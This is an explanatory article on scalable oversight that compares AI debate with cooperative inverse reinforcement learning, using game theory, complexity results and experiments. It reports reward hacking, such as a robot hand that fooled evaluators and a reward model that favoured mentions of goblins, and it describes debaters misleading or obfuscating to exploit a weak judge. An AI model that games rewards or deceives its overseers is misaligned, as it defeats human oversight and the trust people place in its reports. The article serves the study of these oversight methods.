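# AI debate and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as approaches to scalable oversight

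## Two problems in overseeing a more capable AI system

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not judge reliably without help. Few people can check, for example, whether a long computer program contains a hidden security flaw, or whether a summary of forty medical trials represents them fairly. Developers rely on human judgement both to train AI systems and to test them, so training and testing both become less reliable when a system's work is too difficult for people to judge.

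Debate and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) are two proposals that bear on this problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described a game between a person who knows what she wants and a robot that does not know, but is rewarded only for her getting it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The two proposals started from different difficulties.

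The term "scalable oversight" covers two problems, a shortage of human time and a shortage of human knowledge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues asked how to make good use of a limited amount of human oversight, while later work is about how to supervise systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs. If a company's doctors don't have time to read every medical answer an AI gives, more hours would help, but they would not help a company that has no doctors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) illustrate the shortage of knowledge with medical advice. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, but also much that is outdated or debunked. The problem is whether a group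 of people without medical training can get only sound advice from the model without consulting a clinician or a textbook.

### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number for each result, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The rule that assigns the numbers is called the reward function. A reward function for chess is easy to write because it can give one point for a win and none for a loss. Writing one for scrambling an egg is harder because someone would have to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings.

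Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this by learning the reward function from people's choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video-game player in action. The person picked the clip that came closer to the goal. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the robot to score well with the reward model. The three processes ran side by side, so that new behaviour kept producing new clips to compare. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to two clips, it predicts the person's choice by

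$$P(\text{the person picks clip 1}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made.

The method takes little human effort. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a clumsier backflip. Developers later used the same method to train language models, with people comparing pairs of written answers instead of video clips.

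Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human judges with an AI model, which is cheaper and not subject to fatigue. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, consider it natural for developers to use a previous-generation model to judge the next one. The judge may well then be weaker than the system it judges.

Both methods reward whatever the evaluator approves of, and an evaluator can approve of a failed attempt. For example, OpenAI trained a robot hand to grasp an object, but the hand moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared on screen to be holding it. Evaluators approved, and training reinforced the behaviour. Scoring well by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task is called reward hacking. It can happen without any intention to deceive, because reinforcement learning strengthens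 any behaviour that earns reward.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by building into their reward model a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random errors tend to average out over hundreds of comparisons, but errors caused by a camera angle that misleads every evaluator in the same direction do not. OpenAI addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

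A learned reward can also go wrong without anyone being deceived. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several of its models began to talk about goblins. The company had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, but it also scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins or similar creatures. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then trained further models on the output. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, finds no remedy so far that keeps working as systems become more capable.

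### The supervisor cannot tell, or the system does not know

The robot hand is an example of the problem debate was designed to address, in which the supervisor cannot tell whether an answer is correct or an action is safe. Everyone involved knew what a grasp was, but the evaluators had no way to see whether one had taken place.

Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. A person cannot perform others, such as a backflip in a strange robot body, but can recognise when they are done well, and RLHF is enough for these. In harder tasks, the flaw in an answer may be too subtle for the person to find, and the objection to the answer may itself contain a flaw. The person's comparisons are then not a sound basis for training. Debate addresses this by giving a second system an incentive to point out the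 flaws.

CIRL was designed for a different problem, in which the system does not know what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and a textbook example of a vacuum robot. If the robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Anyone watching could see without help that this is wrong. The white lines that fixed the problem with the robot hand would not help here, because the mistake is in the goal the designer wrote down.

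In CIRL, the robot's aim is to serve the person's reward function. The designer does not write this function down, so the robot has to infer it, starting from what the person does. For Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, "sharing" a goal means that a robot watching someone in the morning should learn that she wants coffee, without starting to want coffee itself.

A single request can raise both problems. Suppose a patient asks an AI system which of two treatments to take. The best choice depends partly on whether the published trials favour the first treatment, a matter of fact that the patient cannot check. It also depends on whether the patient considers an extra year of life worth months of nausea, which the system does not know.

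The two problems overlap. The paper that introduced debate opens with the need for AI systems to learn complex human goals, and presents debate as a way to convey such goals when the task is too complicated to judge directly. Christiano and colleagues remark that RLHF could count as a special case of CIRL in which the person can only state preferences. RLHF involves both problems because it is a way to find out what people want, and it fails when people cannot tell which of two results is better.

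Surveys differ on whether they include CIRL among approaches to scalable oversight. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, include both debate and CIRL, along with RLAIF and two schemes in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Bowman and colleagues list debate and several related methods as candidate techniques but omit CIRL. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) sorts the main proposals into task decomposition, AI feedback and debate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses three approaches, including debate but not CIRL.

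Only debate clearly meets the definition of scalable oversight as supervising work that the supervisor could not judge without help. A CIRL game does not by itself make anyone better at checking a proof. Ji and colleagues still include CIRL in their wider grouping because it tries to remove the system's incentive to game oversight, though it leaves the strength of that oversight unchanged. A system with no such incentive would presumably need less checking, but the practical record does not show how far anyone could rely on this. In October 2026 *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no known documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

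### Contest and partnership as games

Game theory makes the difference between a contest and a partnership precise. A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. Suppose that two debaters, A and B, can each argue honestly or mislead, and that an honest debater always shows the judge when the opponent's argument is misleading. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

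| Judge who sees through misleading arguments | B argues honestly | B misleads |
|---|---|---|
| A argues honestly | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| A misleads | −1, +1 | 0, 0 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero. In a debate, each side's payoff is its chance of winning, and the two chances add up to one, so Kenton and colleagues call their version constant-sum. They note that the equilibria are the same as in the zero-sum version.

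A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. To find one, go through the cells and ask of each player whether switching would pay. If both debaters mislead, A can switch to honesty and move from 0 to +1, so that cell is not an equilibrium. If both argue honestly, whoever switches drops from 0 to −1. Honesty on both sides is the only equilibrium in the table. Now replace the judge with one who falls for misleading arguments:

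| Judge who falls for misleading arguments | B argues honestly | B misleads |
|---|---|---|
| A argues honestly | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A misleads | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The only equilibrium is now the cell in which both debaters mislead. Their payoffs there are still 0 and 0, so the change hurts the judge but neither debater. A Nash equilibrium describes where the players' incentives lead, which may not be good for anyone else. Irving and colleagues base their case on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, or in other words, that real debates resemble the first table. They treat this as a claim to be tested by experiment.

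In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. Suppose a person and a robot are making breakfast, which needs both coffee and toast, and the robot tends to burn the toast.

| Breakfast | Robot makes coffee | Robot makes toast |
|---|---|---|
| Person makes coffee | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Person makes toast | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |

Neither player can gain at the other's expense, but they can still do badly. The cell worth 3 to each is a Nash equilibrium, but so is the cell worth 2, where the pair would end up with two pots of coffee if the robot alone changed its choice. Agreeing on the goal therefore does not guarantee that the players will agree on who does what. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the best pair of strategies as the one the players could reach if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, and warn that a real system would have to cope without that assumption. In a CIRL game,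 there is the further problem that only the person can see the numbers in the table, so the robot has to infer them from what the person does.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) points out that the players in a debate are the two AI systems, while the human is a passive judge. In CIRL, the human is one of the players, and her choice of strategy affects how good the outcome is.

### Three forms of adversarial pressure

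Adversarial pressure is one party's effort towards an outcome that defeats another party or the evaluation that party relies on. The term covers several quite different situations in AI training, and debate and CIRL relate differently to each.

One is opposition between AI systems. Designers create it on purpose by rewarding one system for defeating another, as in debate or in the setup Kenton and colleagues used, where a critic argues that a generator's solution is wrong. The loser is the other AI system, and the designers hope that the judge learns something from their arguments.

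Another is exploiting an overseer's errors, which makes the evaluation itself fail, as it did with the robot hand. When the errors are a judge's, this is called judge hacking. Opposition can turn into exploitation without any change in the rules, because a critic can beat a generator either by finding a real mistake or by exploiting a weakness of the judge, such as a preference for long answers.

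The last is a designer's search for worst cases during training. Ji and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to widen the range of situations a system encounters before deployment. The most useful additions are inputs on which the system fails. Here the pressure comes from the supervisor's side. If someone had searched for camera angles that make a miss look like a grasp, they might have found the robot hand's trick before evaluators rewarded it.

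CIRL gives the human and the robot the same payoff, so neither has a reason to oppose the other. If the robot really has that payoff, it also has nothing to gain from exploiting the human's errors. Debate instead makes two AI systems compete, in the hope that giving each a reason to expose the other will leave fewer of the judge's errors open to exploitation.

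## Debate: a zero-sum game before a weaker judge

### The rules

Irving and colleagues set out debate in five steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

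The judge also needs an instruction for picking the winner, and Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding whoever said "the most useful true thing". Debates are needed only for training. A trained system can state its answer and stop after step 2.

Each debater picks its own answer, unlike a lawyer, who has to defend her client even when the other side is right. If both debaters pick the same answer, they compete over who supports it better. Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid a game in which one player earns its reward by fooling the human. A debater can also win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's statements, whereas a speaker in a tournament debate loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered.

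"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a person who asks where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the person leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has no more points that it expects to change the person's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

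A debater may also argue that the question is too hard to answer. The judge should reward this claim only if the debater can defend it, since otherwise a debater could win every debate by saying "nobody can know". The opponent can rebut the claim by giving an argument that settles the question.

### The premises

The case for debate starts from the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honest play the Nash equilibrium. This helps only if training finds that equilibrium or something close to it. The resulting systems must also be about as capable as systems trained without debate, or developers would be tempted to use the less safe ones.

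Irving and colleagues question every part of this argument. A judge may start with a false belief, and people tend to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. The debaters also need to be evenly matched, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. To keep them matched, Irving and colleagues propose self-play, in which a single network plays both sides.

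Self-play produced superhuman Go programs, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why it should converge to optimal play. They describe a cycle that could occur in debate. Both debaters become honest and, with no lies left to practise on, lose the ability to expose them. One then starts lying again and wins for a while. A system close to the equilibrium may still be dishonest, since a debater that expects to lose has a reason to gamble on a misleading argument.

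Learning to debate may make a network less capable by taking up capacity it could have used to learn the answers. Irving and colleagues hope the effect will be small because looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think.

### How far a weak judge can reach

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program H that reads a question q and whatever the debaters have said, then outputs yes or no. H must finish in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters can have unlimited computing power.

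| What the judge hears | The answer is "yes" if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One proposed answer | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| An answer and one reply | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number of turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …: H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃x means "there is an x" and ∀y means "for every y". P contains the questions that the judge can answer alone. NP contains those where she can check a "yes" if someone gives her the right evidence. For example, filling in a very large sudoku is hard, but checking a completed one only requires looking at each row, column and box. Tasks that people can judge but not perform, such as the robot's backflip, belong at the NP level.

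An opponent adds a "for every" condition. Alaska is the best destination if the judge prefers it to every alternative Bob could name. The judge doesn't have to think of the alternatives because Bob has a strong incentive to name the best one. Each further turn adds another alternation between "there exists" and "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class becomes PSPACE, which contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it would need exponential time. One example is finding perfect play in a board game with a limit on the number of moves.

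The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer. The proof is short because computer scientists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written in the alternating form in the table's last row. Irving and colleagues take the theorem as a sign that the judge's weakness need not limit the debaters, though they don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

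A weak judge can be enough because she sees only one line of dispute. Suppose each statement has ten possible replies and a debate lasts six turns. The full tree of arguments then has a million branches, and the correct answer may depend on all of them. If both debaters always choose their strongest reply, the one branch they follow is evidence about the rest, since either debater would have taken a better branch if there had been one. Similarly, a beginner can tell which of two Go professionals is probably the better player by watching them play a single game and counting the score at the end.

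Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover, with no opponent, can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem by responding to the verifier's questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that this result does not carry over to computations that consult an oracle, a black box that gives answers but can't be inspected. Human judgement is such an oracle, because nobody can write down the rule by which a person decides whether a contract clause is fair. The debate theorem still holds when the computation includes an oracle, which is the main theoretical reason for having a second debater.

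### Counting the primes up to 100

Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how a judge can settle a question she could not work out herself. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob points to a half where her count is wrong. Alice then divides that half, and so on.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it | Bob disputes |
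|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 89–90, 1 in 91 | 91 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, so Bob wins. The judge has checked six small sums and one number, and never saw the true counts.

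Alice could have put her extra prime elsewhere in the range, but Bob could still have traced the error to a single number, because a wrong total must have at least one wrong part. If she had said 25, the true count, she could have divided the range truthfully every time, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge. The number of rounds grows slowly with the size of the range, and about 30 halvings are enough for a range of a billion.

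The same method can settle a dispute about a long simulation. Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, and Bob says which half contains the error. The method fails if the simulation involves chance, because Alice could choose the random events so that every step looks plausible while the outcome as a whole is extremely unlikely.

In the prime debate, Bob has to know which half contains the false count, so he must be able to count the primes in any range himself. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which makes this possible.

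### The digit experiment of 2018

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image, while the two debaters saw the whole image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading pixels.

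When the judge saw six pixels picked at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

These results depended on precommitment, a rule that the liar must name its false digit before any pixel is revealed. Without it, the liar could change its answer to fit the pixels already revealed, and the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Precommitment forced the liar to defend one particular falsehood, just as Alice had to defend her claim of 26 primes.

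The rules also left some lies hard to refute. The debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so an honest debater could not disprove the claim that a digit was an 8 by showing that a stroke was missing. Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

The experiment showed that competing debaters can help a judge who lacks information by choosing which evidence to reveal. It did not test verbal argument, nor did it test training, because the debaters were search programs that tried thousands of continuations against the judge before each move. Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. In informal play, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie. Experiments with language models as debaters came later.

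### When the truth takes longer to tell

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) ask when the most persuasive answer is also the true one. They model the world as a long list of features. The debaters know all of them, and each argument truthfully reveals one. The judge updates her belief correctly after each argument but hears only N arguments from each side. If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the truth wins, because an honest debater can reveal everything that matters. If it depends on one more, the judge can end up completely wrong.

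Suppose a judge must decide whether all 20 welds on a bridge are sound, and she initially gives each weld a 50% chance. All of them are sound, and each debater may make ten arguments. The honest debater shows that ten welds are sound, while the dishonest one makes true but irrelevant arguments about the paint. The judge has no information about the other ten welds, so she puts the chance that all 20 are sound at 1 in 1,024 and wrongly concludes that at least one is unsound.

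Other questions leave the judge uncertain until the end. If she has to say whether the number of faulty welds is odd or even, a single unseen weld leaves her at 50%, whatever she knows about the other 19. A dishonest debater can also use up the honest debater's turns. He might reveal that the inspector had no valid licence, and the honest debater then has to use a turn to show that a second inspector repeated the work.

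Debate does better when each argument is an independent piece of evidence. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and each side may make two arguments. The available arguments in favour multiply the odds by 8, 4 and 2, and those against divide them by 4 and 2. Each debater presents its strongest two, so the odds become (8 × 4) / (4 × 2), or 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. All the evidence together would give 8 to 1, or 89%. The judge's estimate is somewhat low but favours the same side as the full evidence, and it doesn't matter who speaks first.

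In other debates the order does matter, and Kovařík and Carey use the difference in outcomes to detect error. If the judge ends at 30% when one debater speaks last and at 70% when the other does, at least one of those results is 20 or more percentage points from the truth. A designer can run this check without knowing the right answer.

The model leaves out general claims, which Irving and colleagues rely on and which Kovařík and Carey agree seem critical to whether debate works. With such claims, Alice would state that all 20 welds are sound. Bob would then have to name a faulty one, and the judge would need to check only that weld. This solves the problem with the bridge as long as Bob can find a faulty weld whenever there is one.

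### Flaws that neither side can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They had closed several loopholes by changing the rules. For example, a debater who used an ambiguous term could no longer choose its meaning after hearing the reply. But they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find, even though both knew the conclusion was false.

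Prime numbers again give a simple example. Let x be the product of two enormous primes, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors of x into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test that shows x is not prime, so he knows that at least one of her ten claims is false. To identify which one, he would have to find a factor of x, and no fast method for doing so is known. RSA encryption relies on this difficulty. If Bob guesses, he will probably pick a claim that is true.

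Bob can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is correct. If one step in a thousand is wrong, the judge has a 0.1% chance of finding it by checking a step at random. Otherwise she will see a correct step, just as she would if the whole argument were correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because Bob could explain to the judge why testing a number is much easier than factoring it. They were more worried by their physics debates. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. The honest arguments could be just as long, and could also fail if any one of many steps was wrong.

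So the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie is not true in general. It holds in the PSPACE theorem because Bob has unlimited computing power and can find any error. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters' computing power is limited, the judge can trust two kinds of argument: those short enough for a debater to check completely, and those robust enough that they would be wrong only if they contained many errors. Later protocols build on one of these two kinds.

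### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the debater to write out every step of its argument. The paper's example is a language model that drafts a legal contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. Having experts read every draft in full would make training far too expensive. Instead, one debater, Alice, writes the contract along with a full argument that every passage does what it should. The other debater, Bob, looks for a faulty step and points to it, and a human expert judges only that step. Bob can't get lost in an obfuscated argument because he can check each written step in turn.

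The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. For a computation of T steps that uses S units of memory, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps and the judge S log T. The number of human judgements stays constant regardless of the task's length. The honest debater can win with this much work even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

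The debaters also rely on human judgement at many steps, but they predict it from what they have learned about people, so only the judge's final check takes a person's time. People don't always give the same answer to the same question, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a version of their result for judgements that vary at random. They also wrote its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

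*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes cases where an AI system's own reasoning is short but the version that a person could follow is too long to produce. Similarly, a programmer may see at a glance that a function is correct but need many pages to justify it to somebody who can't read code. Irving and colleagues had hoped to avoid writing out the whole argument by having debaters expand only the part in dispute, as in the prime debate. But when Alice chooses how to break up an argument, she can choose pieces that nobody can check.

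### Prover-estimator debate

A protocol first released in 2025 lets Alice break the argument into pieces but no longer requires Bob to find the false one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. Bob only has to say how likely each piece is to be true, and it is Alice who must show that he is mistaken. In outline, the debate goes as follows:

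1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a fixed number of subclaims. She also says whether Bob's estimate for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
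4. A program works out whether the claim would hold if the subclaims turned out as Bob expects. Alice gains if his new probabilities disagree with his earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if they disagree in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with Bob's estimate for it.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly, and this judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

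Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Bob first gave a claim a 20% chance of being true, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 70%. If Alice said "too low", she gains an average of 0.5, multiplied by a factor that depends on the round. If she said "too high", she loses the same amount.

Suppose Alice obfuscates by dividing a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, which fits his view that the whole claim is false. Alice has to pick a subclaim where he is wrong. She will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01, and she earns almost nothing.

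Bob's new freedom creates a problem for an honest Alice. He could reject a correct argument by being slightly too doubtful about each of its many parts, and no single estimate would be wrong enough for her to profit from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this through a condition called stability. A step of the argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being different from the truth, the conclusion drawn from them changes with a probability of at most ρε:

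$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

They illustrate the condition with studies of a drug. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that the drug works. About 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 20%, even if the errors tend to occur together. A proof with 20 steps has ρ = 20 because it fails if any one step does, so a 5% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.

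Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. If an honest Alice has a stable way to divide the argument and knows the answer to every subclaim, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does, where d is the number of times the argument is divided. In the other direction, for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob, with not much more computing power than she has, who keeps her average payoff below

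$$\frac{\text{share of questions that Alice answers correctly}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more work. Lying therefore doesn't pay, and this holds whether or not the argument is stable. An unstable argument loses even when it is correct, so the protocol gives up some true answers to avoid accepting false ones.

The guarantees are weaker in practice than they may sound. With ρ = 4 and three divisions, the payoff for complete honesty can be as small as 1/256. Bob's work is proportional to 1/η², which is about 6.6 million when η is a tenth of that payoff, before any other factor. His work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small. The proof establishes only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him requires the true answers, so training would have to find him in some other way.

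The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem. Three co-authors found it and repaired the theorem by changing the definition of stability. No one yet knows how many real arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that scientific claims supported by many noisy studies may be stable. They suggest that mathematical proofs are not, but that a computer could check them instead.

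A sufficiently robust argument may not need a second debater. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable systems, at least one of which tells the truth, and they give protocols with a single prover. These work for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements in them are wrong. The verifier can then check a sample whose size depends on how much error the result can tolerate, not on the total number of judgements. If the result depends on every judgement, the verifier would have to check them all, and other researchers have proved that no single-prover method works for every such computation. An opponent is therefore most valuable when one hidden mistake can overturn the conclusion, but these arguments are also the easiest to obfuscate. The single-prover protocols also apply only to tasks written as logical circuits, so an argument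 in ordinary language would first have to be translated into that form.

### How much the judge has to read

Even a debate that reliably favours the truth would be of little use if the judge had to read all of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of deciding correctly. The transcript can be any length, because the measure counts only the bits the judge reads.

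Cross-examination saves the judge time. Imagine a computation of about a million simple operations, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. Naming one operation out of a million takes 20 bits, so the judge reads Bob's 20 bits, the result Alice gave for that operation, and the two values that went into it. She can decide the debate after reading these 23 bits. For a computation with N operations, she reads log₂ N + 3 bits.

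The same procedure can apply to the judge's work. If judging a debate would require a long calculation, Alice can write that out too, and Bob can point to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that every problem debate can decide efficiently needs a number of queries proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question in bits. These problems include all of PSPACE.

They estimate that the judge needs around 20 queries for an input of a million bits. That is the minimum for any question whose answer can depend on every bit, because a judge who reads fewer than 20 bits can't reach a million different positions in the input. The actual number may be a few times higher. For example, if evaluating the debate took n² operations for an input of n bits, the bound would be 43.

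A human judge reads whole claims rather than single bits, and she may need an hour to understand one disputed claim about a contract. The result also applies only to debaters with unlimited computing power, so it assumes Bob can always find Alice's mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters had realistic limits, and whether debates between language models would follow the same pattern.

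## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: a shared goal that only the human knows

In the debates described so far, the judge knew what she wanted from an answer, even if she couldn't tell whether she was getting it. In CIRL, the robot doesn't know what the person wants and has to find out while it works.

### The elements of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write a CIRL game as a list of elements:

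$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

| Element | Meaning | Example: making breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Where the cups are, whether the kettle is full |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Fill the kettle, slice bread, open a cupboard |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The robot burns the toast one time in ten |
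| Θ | The possible reward parameters θ | How much she values coffee, tea and toast |
| R | The reward, given the state, both actions and θ | A high number if she wants coffee and gets it |
| P₀ | The prior probabilities of each starting state and θ | Seven people in ten prefer coffee |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | Coffee now is worth more than coffee at noon |

At the start, chance picks a state and a value of θ according to P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ, which stays fixed for the whole game. At each step t, both players see the state, choose an action, and then see what the other chose. Both receive the same reward, and the best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total:

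$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

If γ is 0.9, a reward counts for 90% of its value when it comes one step later and for about 35% when it comes ten steps later.

The robot's strategy can depend on all the states and actions it has observed, but not on θ or the rewards. If it could see the reward after each step, it could learn what the human wants by trial and error.

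The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, so each has a reason to do so only when it raises their shared reward. The definition also assumes that the human has a fixed reward function and knows it, which may not be true of people.

### How CIRL differs from related methods

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's reward function from her behaviour, usually assuming that her behaviour is close to optimal. If she wants coffee, a robot that adopted her reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself, and CIRL rules this out.

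Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out a less obvious flaw in IRL. It treats the person as if she were acting alone while the robot watches, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and warn against leaving the pot on the hotplate. The learner might ask what a button does, or make an undrinkable first cup. IRL doesn't fit this behavior because it treats every action as an efficient attempt to get coffee.

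In RLHF, a person judges the results without taking part in the task. In a CIRL game, she acts in the same world as the robot, and the reward depends on what happens in that world rather than on her judgment of it, so the robot hand's trick would have earned no reward. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) add that RLHF as developers apply it to language models rewards single replies, which discourages a model from asking what the user meant.

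This advantage holds in the game as defined. But nobody can directly measure θ in a real person, so anyone who trains a robot to play the game needs another way to compute the reward.

In 2014, Fern and colleagues described a similar problem, in which an assistant helps a person reach a goal that the assistant can't see. Their hidden-goal model treats the person as part of the environment, so the assistant takes her behaviour as given and works out how best to respond to it. In CIRL, she is a second decision-maker who can change her behaviour to make herself easier to understand.

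Economists study a related problem, in which an employer sets incentives so that an employee with her own wishes will act in the employer's interest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot has no wishes of its own, so any conflict comes entirely from its not knowing what the human wants. That makes it natural to assume that the human and the robot receive the same payoff, but the argument leaves out the possibility that training produces a system with some other aim.

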